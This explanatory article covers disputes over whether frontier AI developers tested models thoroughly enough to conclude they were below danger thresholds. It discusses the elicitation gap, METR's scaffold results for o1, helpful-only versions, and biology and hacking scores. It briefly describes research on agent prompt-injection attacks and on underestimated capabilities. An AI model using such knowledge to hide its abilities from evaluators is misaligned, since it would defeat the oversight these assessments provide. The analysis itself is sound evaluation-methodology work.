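# Disputes over elicitation effort, testing time and tested checkpoints in frontier AI assessments

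## How a developer concludes that a model is below a danger threshold

Developers of the most capable AI models test whether a new model could help someone do severe harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. They run these tests, called frontier AI assessments, during training and before release. Developers often report publicly that the model did not reach the level of ability that would have called for extra safeguards.

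Since late 2024, critics outside the companies have disputed several of these results. They say testers failed to bring out the model's full abilities, had too few days to test it, or tested a different version from the one customers received. The main cases concern OpenAI's o1 (2024), o3 (2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (2026). Each complaint challenges the inference from a low test score to the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

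### Frameworks, thresholds and the people who decide

A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out in advance which dangerous abilities it will look for, what level of each is too much, and what extra safeguards or limits on release will apply if a model reaches that level. The level is called a capability threshold. A below-threshold conclusion is a developer's finding that a model does not reach a given threshold. The public usually learns of it from the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards.

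Frameworks vary considerably in how binding they are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision.

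OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which was in force when the company released o1, named the decision-makers. A Preparedness team ran the tests and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company. The group made recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee made the decision and could do so without the group. The board could reverse that decision. The framework also provided for outside audits but gave the auditors no vote.

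### How OpenAI rated o1

The 2023 framework covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI rated a model's risk in each category as Low, Medium, High or Critical. It could release a model only if the model scored Medium or below with its safeguards in place, so the relevant threshold for o1's release was between Medium and High.

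OpenAI (2024) described in the o1 system card how it turned test results into risk ratings. Staff tested versions of the model throughout training and ran a final round of tests before launch. They compared the results with "indicators", which tie test results to risk levels. When a result met or approached an indicator's threshold, the Safety Advisory Group analyzed the data further before deciding on a risk level. The group rated o1 Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy.

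OpenAI's cybersecurity rating for o1 depended on judgment as well as test scores. OpenAI gave o1 more than a hundred capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hacker must find a hidden string of text inside a deliberately vulnerable system. With twelve attempts at each, o1 solved 46% of the high-school challenges, 13% of the college ones and 13% of the professional ones. But the framework defined a Medium-level model as one that makes attackers markedly more productive, for example by more than halving the time they need for key tasks. OpenAI reported no measurement of attackers' working time for o1, so people had to judge what the challenge results implied about attacks.

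Reviewers can also change a rating after it is given. Nine specialists held 42 conversations with a version of o1 that lacked safety training, to see whether it could help with radiological or nuclear weapons. They rated four of the conversations High, but additional experts reviewed those four and lowered each to Medium or Low.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the Low and Medium levels and kept two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at Critical could create an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place even during development.

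Crossing a danger threshold places heavy demands on a developer. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its unreleased model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it then paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for such monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. A company avoids these demands if it concludes that a model is below the threshold, which is reason enough for outsiders to check its work.

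### Why a failure proves less than a success

OpenAI's o1 solved 13% of the college-level hacking challenges, while o1-preview had solved 25%. OpenAI attributed the difference largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions. If that is right, as it may well be, the score fell by about half for a reason that had little to do with hacking ability.

A success is much harder to misread than a failure. A model that finds the flag in a capture-the-flag challenge is able to do so, unless it cheated or had seen the answer. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it has many other possible explanations. Some failures are spurious, meaning that they have a fixable cause, such as the model misusing the required format for tool calls.

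Elicitation tries to rule out these other explanations by getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompting, tools, scaffolding, more computing at run time or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the model's test score and the score it would get with a stronger but still feasible elicitation effort.

A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it act as an agent by calling tools, keeping notes, retrying and choosing among options. The choice of scaffold can greatly affect test results. In one test, o1 had to look up a published gene sequence in an online archive. It succeeded in 83% of runs with OpenAI's own scaffold and in 17% with a web-browsing scaffold from the testing company Ranger. The exact figures are not reliable because there were few runs, but a tester who had only Ranger's scaffold would have judged o1 much less capable of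 this task.

Extra attempts are another form of elicitation. If a model solves a task one time in ten and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in twelve attempts is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. An attacker who can tell a working exploit from a broken one may be able to make far more than twelve attempts.

A model that refuses to write an exploit scores zero, just like a model that cannot write one. Developers therefore often test a helpful-only model, an internal version trained to answer even unsafe requests, so that they do not mistake refusal for inability.

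Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for catastrophic risks, argued that elicitation by default yields existence proofs, since one prompt that gets a model through a task is strong evidence that the model has the ability. A claim of inability would need a completeness proof, which would show that no reasonable prompt works, but there are far too many reasonable prompts to try them all. In Chan's view, a claim of inability therefore depends in practice on the unstated premise that the testers tried as hard as anyone feasibly could after release. Chan thought this premise almost certainly false, because a model gets so little testing before release compared with the use it gets afterward.

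In the o1 system card, OpenAI called its evaluations a lower bound on risk and said that more prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out behavior its tests had missed. METR, which had tested an earlier version of o1, likewise declined to treat its own result as a good upper bound. OpenAI's 2025 framework describes any one-time elicitation of a frontier model as a lower bound too. But a lower bound doesn't show that a model is below a danger threshold, because the model may be capable of more than the tests found. To conclude that it is below the threshold, a developer needs some reason to believe that its capabilities have an upper bound below that level.

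### The inference as an inequality

That reason has to cover every way in which the true ability of the released model could exceed the score on the page. Written out, a below-threshold conclusion requires that

**measured score + sampling error + elicitation gap + change between tested and released version < threshold**

The threshold here is a test score that the developer chose in advance to represent the dangerous ability. It can be hard to judge whether that choice was sensible, as the capture-the-flag example shows.

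Sampling error comes from using a limited number of tasks and attempts. The last term on the left arises because a model keeps changing during training. A checkpoint is a version of the model saved during training, and the launch candidate is the checkpoint that the developer intends to release. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several ordinary checkpoints, several helpful-only ones and the final release candidate. OpenAI described the version of o1 behind its own ratings as "near-final", a word that later became part of a dispute. Later training may add ability or remove it. Helpful-only models shrink the elicitation gap by removing refusals, but they differ from the version on sale.

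In an example with invented numbers, a developer decides that a score of 50% on a set of hacking tasks would indicate a dangerous level of ability. It tests a model on 100 tasks, and the model solves 35.

If the tasks are a fair sample of those that matter, the standard error is √(0.35 × 0.65 / 100), or about 4.8 percentage points. A one-sided 95% margin is 1.645 times that, about 8 points. Suppose the developer also allows 2 points for training after the test. Whether it can conclude that the model is below the threshold then depends on the size of the elicitation gap.

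In case A, the testers kept improving the scaffold until further work added almost nothing, then added 3 points to the score to allow for whatever they missed. The total is 48, which is still below the danger threshold, but not by much.

In case B, the testers stopped at their first working scaffold. They read the 65 failures and judge 26 spurious. They expect that modest effort would fix half of those 26, and that the model would then solve 10 of those 13 tasks. The gap is 10 points and the total is 55.

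Case C is case B again with 400 tasks instead of 100, and with the same rates of success and spurious failure.

| Invented case | Measured score | Sampling error | Elicitation gap | Version change | Total | Below 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: thorough elicitation | 35 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 48 | Yes |
| B: first scaffold only | 35 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 55 | No |
| C: as B, with 400 tasks | 35 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 51 | No |

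The measured score is the same 35% each time. Case B does not show that the model is dangerous. The best single guess there is about 45%, or 47% with the version change, which is still under the line. The developer has merely lost its grounds for saying so with confidence. Case C shows why more testing of the same kind may not help. Sampling error is random and shrinks as the tasks multiply, whereas the elicitation gap pushes in one direction and stays where it is until somebody improves the elicitation. (Adding up the allowances like this is cautious, since they are unlikely all to be needed at once. A developer could defend a somewhat smaller total.)

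The score can also be a time horizon, which METR often reports. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes 50% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating each agent's success rate to the time people took. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, it was around 50 minutes. Horizons at 80% success were about a fifth as long. Each agent was a model together with its scaffold, so a time horizon has an elicitation gap like any other score.

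Testing time affects the inequality indirectly, by limiting how far an evaluator can shrink the other terms. The testing window is the period in which the evaluator has access to a model before a release or a decision. In that period, the evaluator can run more tasks to reduce the sampling error, read failed attempts and repair the scaffold to narrow the elicitation gap, and repeat the key tests on the launch candidate to account for the version change. Each of these takes days that are then largely unavailable for the others. A short window therefore leaves larger allowances on the left-hand side, which matter most when the measured score is already close to the threshold. The conclusion can still be correct, and an evaluator with a good scaffold ready and a model far below the threshold may need very little time.

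### Judgment and safety margins

The companies' main reply, in principle, is that a test score alone should not decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under the 2025 framework, scores inform the decision, but the Safety Advisory Group also weighs how sound the tests were. It can ask for a "deep dive" such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behavior), a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026, adds safety margins. It also says that OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had crossed it but could not rule that out.

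Astra is the clearest instance. In early August 2026, OpenAI acted because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold, and it kept testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that by September 1 the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack that ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI then declared the Critical threshold met. Because the attack proved that the model had the capability, there was no elicitation gap left to dispute.

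A developer can also build a margin into the scoring. OpenAI (2026) counted refusals as successes on some tests in the system card for the released model, GPT-6 Astra, to get a conservative upper bound.

Scores can also overstate a model's dangerous abilities. The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that passing a test that stands in for a dangerous ability does not establish that the model has that ability. A model may do well on exam questions about laboratory work and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. The inequality leaves out this possible overstatement, although counting it would help the developer's case.

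The companies are also right that no test can exclude every future improvement. Scaffolds keep getting better after a release, so requiring tests to account for all later gains would rule out every below-threshold conclusion. Chan suggested a more modest standard, under which evaluators can get a reasonable upper bound on a model's capabilities if they have some advantage over later users, such as a model without refusal training or a little fine-tuning. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets a similar standard. Its tests are meant to approximate what the relevant adversary could extract, using the highest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses and the best scaffolds available, with fine-tuning where OpenAI plans to release the model's weights.

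The two sides' stated positions are therefore close, and the remaining question is mostly a factual one, whether the margin for a given model was larger than the gap. Outsiders can check that only if they know both quantities. For o1's cybersecurity rating, OpenAI published the scores and the verdict but no estimate of the margin or the gap.

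## How much outside testers' results depended on elicitation

METR's tests of the o1 models are the best early evidence on how large an elicitation gap can be. METR tested o1-preview in September 2024 and an unfinished version of o1 later that year. Each model did worse than a public competitor on a basic scaffold, but matched or beat it after a fairly modest redesign of the scaffold. METR also estimated how many of the remaining failures were spurious, which shows roughly how far its scores could have understated the models' capabilities.

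### Elicitation step by step

Six months earlier, in guidelines from March 2024, METR (2024) had asked testers to aim for a score that reflects what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without having to do all of that work themselves. Testers start with two sets of tasks, a development set for practice and a test set for the final score. The split guards against a scaffold that does well only because someone tuned it to the tasks being scored.

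The tester first runs the model in a basic scaffold. At a minimum, the model should be able to reason in writing before it acts, run commands on a computer and see the output, and keep track of a task too long to fit in the text it can process at once. It should also have some fine-tuning in following instructions and using tools. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, the tester uses the best one.

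Then someone reads the failed attempts and sorts them.

| Kind of failure | Examples | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off part of the task instructions; the model refuses; the model submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget left | Fix it and rerun, or count the attempt as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on the development set, and let any failures on the test set stand |
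| Tradeoff | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Either treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development set and let the rest stand |

A failure of judgment counts as spurious if an attentive non-expert could spot and correct it, and if it keeps recurring in the same direction. A model that always underestimates its task's difficulty has a correctable habit, but if it sometimes underestimates and sometimes overestimates the difficulty, it probably has a real weakness.

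Next the tester changes the prompts, tools or code and runs the development set again. The tester repeats this until no spurious failures remain and they have either dealt with every major kind of failure or fixed the top five and found new ones taking their place. The tester runs the test set only after that, and fixes only spurious failures there.

METR called these recommendations reasoned guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way. In its *Autonomy Evals Guide*, METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do the work within a month. The guide also warns that testers will underestimate the model's ability if they mistake a fixable fault for a real weakness, and overestimate it if they make the opposite mistake.

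The sorting depends on human judgment, so METR proposed that a third party check it by reading the transcripts, which can take a lot of work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts from the institute's own tests, many of them dozens of pages long, and examines them for refusals, faults in tool use and characteristic ways of failing. Under METR's guidelines, a tester's decisions about what to rerun or exclude should never lower the total score. A drop after the reruns may mean that somebody is gaming the test.

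### METR's tests of o1-preview and o1

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* of September 2024 summarizes METR's first round of tests on o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. METR ran the models as agents on multi-step tasks in virtual computer environments. On basic scaffolds, both seemed to struggle to use tools and respond to what happened in the environment, and o1-preview scored below public models. Yet both seemed better than public models at writing a piece of code in one step, making sensible plans and suggesting corrections.

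An agent that plans well but uses its tools poorly may do better with a different scaffold, so METR built one in which the o1 models advised other models and the agent chose among several options at each step. These agents did about as well as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best public model on METR's tasks. METR also gave o1-preview seven tasks based on some of the hardest parts of AI research, and the model made non-trivial progress on two. It did somewhat worse than the best public model, though slow responses from OpenAI's servers made the comparison imprecise.

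METR concluded that neither model exceeded the best existing public model it had evaluated, but it could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities. It thought the results were too low. Only a small proportion of o1-preview's remaining failures seemed to reflect fundamental limits, and METR expected that more computing power at run time or a little fine-tuning would raise the scores.

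Elicitation made an even larger difference in the second round, which OpenAI summarized in December 2024. METR's *Evaluation reports* dates the fuller account to January 31, 2025. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of o1, which again seemed to do worse than a public model on a simple baseline scaffold. METR then adapted the scaffold slightly, partly by having the agent select among six options at each step. With the adapted scaffold, o1 did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on the baseline scaffold, and about as well as people who had two hours for each attempt.

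The same checkpoint ranked below or above the best public model depending on the software used to run it. The comparison is a little unfair to Claude, which stayed on the baseline scaffold while o1 had one fitted to it. METR tried the o1-preview adaptations on other models and saw smaller, mixed effects, so a better scaffold alone would probably not have restored Claude's lead over o1. OpenAI does not mention such a check in its summary of the second round.

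METR compared o1's overall score on a suite of tasks with the scores of people limited to two hours, who will also fail the longer tasks. The match therefore does not mean that o1 could do any task a person can do in two hours, and it is not a time horizon.

### Why METR gave no upper bound

METR gave four reasons for not treating the o1 result as a good upper bound. The score had risen significantly with the first efforts to tailor the scaffold. Even after tailoring, about 70% of the failures METR observed were likely spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. METR did not know which tool formats OpenAI had trained the model on. Finally, METR found the model's reasoning impressive, because it had worked out the hidden rules of a complex environment by observation and experiment, a task METR had never seen a public model solve.

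The first problem is that testers may stop too soon. If scores are still climbing when testing ends, the last score is weak evidence of where they would have leveled off. In its guidelines, METR asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally to let another team try to improve it. Testers who think that most failures have a fixable cause can't honestly make that declaration.

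The missing tool formats matter because a model learns in training to call tools in a particular format, such as a command inside a structured message. If the scaffold is built for a different format, the model's calls may come out malformed, and it fails tasks it could otherwise do. OpenAI knew the right formats, so METR's elicitation gap may well have been larger than OpenAI's. That is a reason not to treat METR's troubles as proof that OpenAI's own tests were poor. It also means that METR's result could not confirm OpenAI's Low rating for autonomy, which is the purpose of an outside check.

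One commentator took the 70% figure to mean that large gains were easy to get, and said faults in tool format were very easy to fix. Lawrence Chan replied that METR defined "spurious" rather broadly, including many problems it did not expect small scaffold changes to fix. In experiments with earlier models, Chan said, about half of such failures could be fixed with little effort.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts, and 42 of the 60 failures (70%) are spurious. If half of those 42 are easy to fix, and all 21 succeed after the repair, the agent's score rises from 40% to 61%. Without Chan's correction, all 42 would count as successes and the score would be 82%.

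Even 61% is generous, since an agent that finally calls its tools correctly can still get the answer wrong. In general,

**corrected score = s + (1 − s) × p × f × r**

where s is the measured success rate, p the spurious share of failures, f the share of spurious failures that are cheap to fix, and r the success rate of repaired attempts. The 61% assumes that r is 1. A more sober guess is that repaired attempts succeed as often as attempts that had no spurious fault in the first place. In the example there were 58 of those, 40 successes and 18 real failures, so r is 40/58, or 69%. The corrected score is then about 54%.

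The choice of r matters most when the measured score is low. This table keeps p at 70% and f at 50%.

| Measured score (invented) | Corrected score if every repaired attempt succeeds | Corrected score if repaired attempts do as well as fault-free ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41.5% | 18.5% |
| 40% | 61% | 54.5% |
| 80% | 87% | 86.5% |

The two assumptions give nearly the same answer when the measured score is 80%. When it is 10%, the model is about four times as good as it looked under one assumption and not quite twice as good under the other. Conclusions that a model is below a threshold tend to rest on low scores, so counting spurious failures does not settle them, and someone has to fix what caused the failures and run the tasks again.

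Chan reported that METR had seen substantial gains in o1-preview's performance on agent tasks from only a few days of human effort, and that new scaffolds such as AIDE substantially improved the model's coding after its release. However, Chan had not seen groundbreaking advances from better scaffolding and expected much the same for o1.

### Post-training against scaffolding

Before o1, there was some reason to think scaffolds mattered less than this. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) sorted the ways of improving a finished model into tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several candidate answers and generating better training data. They compared these by the extra training compute that would have brought the same improvement, which they call the compute-equivalent gain.

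METR (2024) tested how much OpenAI's training and METR's own later improvements to the agent raised GPT-4's score on 195 fairly easy agent tasks. In a basic scaffold, the raw model, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation, succeeded on 5% of the tasks. OpenAI's June 2023 version succeeded on 30% in the same scaffold. METR then added better tools and had the agent generate eight possible actions at each step, with a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picking the best. These changes raised the score to 38%, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

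METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once someone competent has trained it to act as an agent. That conclusion would have predicted the o1 results badly a few months later, when a choice among six options, together with other small changes, moved a model from below the best public competitor to above it. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4 already worked tolerably well in METR's basic scaffold and o1 did not. METR also knew that the choice of agent could make a score misleadingly low, because two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and one based on the LangChain library, did noticeably worse than its own very simple scaffold with the same model.

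Measurements from 2026 mostly support the idea that the choice of scaffold matters a lot when one of the options suits the model badly, but not much otherwise. By then, METR had turned its work on o1-preview into a standard scaffold called Triframe. Before each action, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The agent then carries out only the top-rated one. METR's other standard scaffold, ReAct, has the model take an action, look at the result and repeat.

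Critics suspected that these general-purpose scaffolds performed much worse than the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, which the companies have optimized for their own models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 by comparing time horizons across many random resamples of the results. Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, than in the general-purpose scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples. GPT-5 had a longer time horizon in Codex, OpenAI's agent, than in Triframe in 14.5% of them. Neither difference was statistically significant, and earlier METR checks on other models had not found major improvements either.

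The products also had problems in this setting. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although there was no user. In one task that limited how often the agent could query a function, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code repeatedly used most of its queries in an automated script that did not print the results. METR also found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, and rescored them. The METR researcher thought small changes to the two products might make them moderately better at such tasks, but doubted that OpenAI's specialized GPT-5-Codex model would have more than twice the horizon of ordinary GPT-5. That is reassuring for comparing models, but a doubling would bring a model whose horizon is already half of some danger threshold up to that threshold.

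*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, reports a similar result from a larger test, which ran three open-weight models on 642 tasks in three scaffolds. The choice of task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of six comparisons between scaffolds showed a significant difference, of 1.7 points. Scaffolds mainly changed the number of tokens used (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. This test also produced spurious failures in 13 runs, where the agent and the grading program used different copies of the same software and the grading program crashed.

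A survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), compares the effects of scaffolds and better models. On programming tasks, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 in the same scaffold raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. By contrast, recent Claude and Gemini models scored 2 to 4 points higher with their developers' own scaffolds than with the best open-source scaffolds.

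Other results are much less comfortable for anyone hoping to ignore the scaffold:

- *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4 gained 14 to 16 points on a programming benchmark when it moved from a common open-source scaffold to xAI's own.
- According to *Mingbird* (2026), Starace compared five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that call for browsing and other tools, and found differences of up to 28 points for a single model.
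- *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 67% of a set of customer-service tasks in one scaffold and 40% in another.

The customer-service figures come from 15 tasks, so the difference is only four tasks. When the testers reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with identical settings, its score rose from 73% to 87%, a change of two tasks. Noise could explain much of the gap, although the weaker scaffold scored lowest with all three models tested, which is unlikely to happen by chance alone.

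Grok 4's case looks more like o1's. Its large gain came from moving the model from a general scaffold to one that xAI had built using whatever it knew about the model. When METR tested o1 in 2024, it had a new kind of model, no information about the model's tool formats and a scaffold designed for other models, so a large gap was to be expected. By 2026 METR had years of experience with reasoning models and a scaffold first developed for one of them. Its finding that commercial agents do no better than this scaffold is good evidence about Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on software tasks, but not about the o1 tests or the next model that works in an unfamiliar way.

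### Where more tokens stopped helping

Testers can also let an agent work for longer, usually by raising its token budget. To see whether a larger budget would help, they often count how many finished runs had succeeded by various points, such as 100,000 tokens. If that number levels off well before the limit, the limit probably did not hold the agent back.

The performance of METR's GPT-4 agents leveled off by 500,000 tokens. METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code a budget of 8 million tokens and was somewhat worried that its performance had not leveled off by then. It reran the test with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed.

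Results from hacking tests are more mixed. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes runs of two models with budgets of 2.5 and 5 million tokens. Most of the tasks the models solved came from the easier of two hacking benchmarks, and the great majority of successes took fewer than 2.5 million tokens. New successes came much more slowly after 150,000 tokens. On the harder benchmark, Cybench, a much larger budget made almost no difference to one model's results.

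*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench rose with the budget, but by very different amounts for different models. DeepSeek v4 Pro showed almost no gain because the testers had capped its budget at a low level from the start, so its finished runs gave almost no information about what a larger budget would do. On defensive tasks, in which agents investigate possible intrusions, a larger budget brought no meaningful improvement. More tokens help an attacker who can keep trying things and see whether they work, but an investigator may not get that kind of feedback.

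*AgentXploit* (2026) provides the clearest test of what a plateau means. It studies attacks on AI agents in which the attacking system reads the target agent's code, looks for a path by which hostile input could reach a sensitive operation, and then tries to carry out the attack. OpenAI's Codex succeeded in 38.4% of cases at its ordinary token budget and in 45.8% with four times as many tokens. Raising the budget further, to match that of a purpose-built system, increased its success rate only to 46.3%.

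A tester who had only Codex could reasonably have concluded that elicitation was complete, since the last increase in budget raised its success rate by only half a point. On the same budget, the purpose-built system succeeded in 59.3% of cases, 13 points more than Codex. The plateau was therefore specific to Codex used in that way, and a tester could have exceeded it by building a better scaffold. The purpose-built system had not obviously reached its limit either. It failed 29 times in its first full run, and in 20 of those it never found the path for the attack, so finding that path is a fairly clear place to start improving it.

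## Whether developers tested the most capable version they could make

METR, an outside evaluator, had to guess at o1's tool formats. Developers know how they trained their models, can switch off refusals, and can train a model further on the skill that worries them. If they use these advantages, their tests should come closer to the model's full ability than an outsider's. Critics have checked which versions developers tested and have often concluded that the developer could have made a more capable one.

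### How the choice of version changes a biology score

Refusals lower test scores most directly. OpenAI's (2025) system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini describes a test with long written questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat. The launch candidates consistently refused all the operational planning steps. The helpful-only versions scored above 20% in every category, and OpenAI noted that the test was almost too easy to be informative. A user who gets around the refusals has something much closer to the helpful-only model.

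Missing tools can lower a score too. On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists seldom write down, web browsing gave the o3 launch candidate a 7% uplift but gave o4-mini none. However, a model that can browse may find the answer online without working anything out, so OpenAI left browsing results out of its chart of hacking challenges. Neither testing with browsing nor testing without it is quite right, because a real attacker can look up almost everything except the solution.

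A helpful-only model has learned to comply with unsafe requests, but not necessarily to carry them out well. To build that skill, a developer can fine-tune a version of the model on tasks from the dangerous field.

| Version tested | What can still hold its score down |
|---|---|
| Launch candidate | Refusals, missing tools, lack of specialized training |
| Helpful-only model | Missing tools, lack of specialized training |
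| Helpful-only model with tools | Lack of specialized training |
| Version fine-tuned for the dangerous field, with tools | Training that was too short or used poor data |

OpenAI's results on ProtocolQA show how much the choice of tested version can matter. The research organization FutureHouse wrote the original multiple-choice questions about common laboratory protocols, and OpenAI turned 108 of them into open-ended questions. Each describes a protocol with a serious error and the result of carrying it out, and the model has to explain how to fix the procedure. For comparison, 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience had a median score of 42% and a consensus score of 54%. Every version of o3 and o4-mini scored below 54%, and only the helpful-only o3 with browsing scored above 42%.

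o3 was worse or better than a typical expert at this task, depending on which version OpenAI tested. To its credit, OpenAI published the results for all of them. Under its framework, testers should approximate what an adversary could extract, so the assessment should rely on the highest result.

The exact ranking may partly reflect chance, though. With 108 questions, the standard error of a score near 42% is about 4.7 points, which could put a model on either side of the median. OpenAI's published confidence intervals may be too narrow to show this because, as the company acknowledged, they reflect how a model's answers vary on the same questions but don't fully reflect how the questions vary.

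OpenAI concluded that o3 was below the High threshold for biology, but only by a very small margin, since it also concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI reported no biology score for a version of o3 trained to be as good as possible at biology, so readers could not tell whether such a version would have reached the threshold.

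### Whether o1-preview had failed its biology tests

A similar dispute had started with o1-preview. OpenAI rated that model Medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk because it was significantly more useful than Google to trained experts planning an attack. A High rating would have meant that it could also help someone with only basic training in a relevant field. OpenAI ruled this out, arguing that making such a weapon takes hands-on laboratory skills the model could not replace.

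In October 2024 a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence examined the evidence for that claim. OpenAI was developing a hands-on laboratory study with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it released o1-preview before the study was done and relied on three multiple-choice tests. The post argued that such a test supports the claim that a model can't help a novice in a laboratory only if the test is clearly easier than giving that help and the model clearly fails it. If the model passes, or if the test is harder than the real task, the result doesn't settle whether the model could help.

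| Test | o1-preview | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | 74.5% for a near-final version, 81% for the final one | About 79%, with web access |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 69.1% for a near-final version | OpenAI gave no figure |
| Cloning Scenarios, on multi-step DNA experiments | 39.4% for a near-final version | About 60%, with specialized software |

On ProtocolQA, o1-preview did about as well as experts who could search the web. OpenAI had not reported the experts' score, although FutureHouse had published it. The tacit knowledge test had no expert score for comparison. The blogger pointed out that such tests often contain faulty questions, so a score of 69% might already match an expert's.

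The only clear failure was on Cloning Scenarios. The test has 41 questions, which gives a standard error of nearly 8 points, but a gap of about 20 points is still probably real. Four of the five results OpenAI reported on this test were exactly 39.4%, which made the blogger wonder whether the measurement had gone wrong. However, FutureHouse designed the test to see whether models can assist professional biologists, and a question typically takes an expert 10 to 60 minutes. Some biological threats also don't involve cloning, so a model could fail the test and still be a good laboratory coach.

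o1-preview may have scored lower because it had to answer in one go, while experts broke each problem into steps, and because it lacked the experts' DNA software. The lack of software now seems a weaker explanation, because the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview and other models such tools in a pilot study and saw no clear effect on the cloning test.

In earlier work by OpenAI, novices scored 20% to 30% on long biology questions with only the internet, and 50% to 70% with help from GPT-4o. GPT-4o alone seemed to score about zero. These figures come from different reports, and OpenAI may have changed the questions or the scoring in between. Still, they suggest that a model's score on its own can badly understate how much it helps a person who can ask it follow-up questions.

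OpenAI later published the missing expert scores for the tacit knowledge test in the o3 system card: 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile and 80% for the experts' consensus. If the questions were the same, o1-preview had done better than about four in five individual experts but worse than the experts as a group, which supports the blogger. However, most versions of o3 scored below the median expert once OpenAI made ProtocolQA open-ended, so the multiple-choice format had probably inflated o1-preview's score.

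The blogger claimed only that the published tests could not show whether o1-preview had reached the High threshold, and that criticism was correct. The post also suggested forecasting how elicitation might improve after release. Anthropic had done so for Claude 3, giving a 30% chance that the model would cross an early-warning line within three months.

### The 2025 review of company reports

By June 2025 the complaint had grown to cover three companies. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often reported strong results on dangerous tasks and then declared the models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

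| Company | Objection to the biology conclusion | Objection to the hacking conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 did well on four tests, and OpenAI did not explain why it was still below High | Deep Research, a web-research agent, solved 70% of professional challenges without internet access, and OpenAI named no score that would indicate danger |
| Google DeepMind | For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gave results on six multiple-choice tests with no human comparison | The scores were low enough to suggest safety, but DeepMind did not state its thresholds |
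| Anthropic | It put Sonnet 4 below the level that calls for strong safeguards, but mostly did not explain what its thresholds meant | Opus 4 solved two of four network challenges, up from none for Sonnet 3.7, and the reasoning for ruling out danger was unclear |

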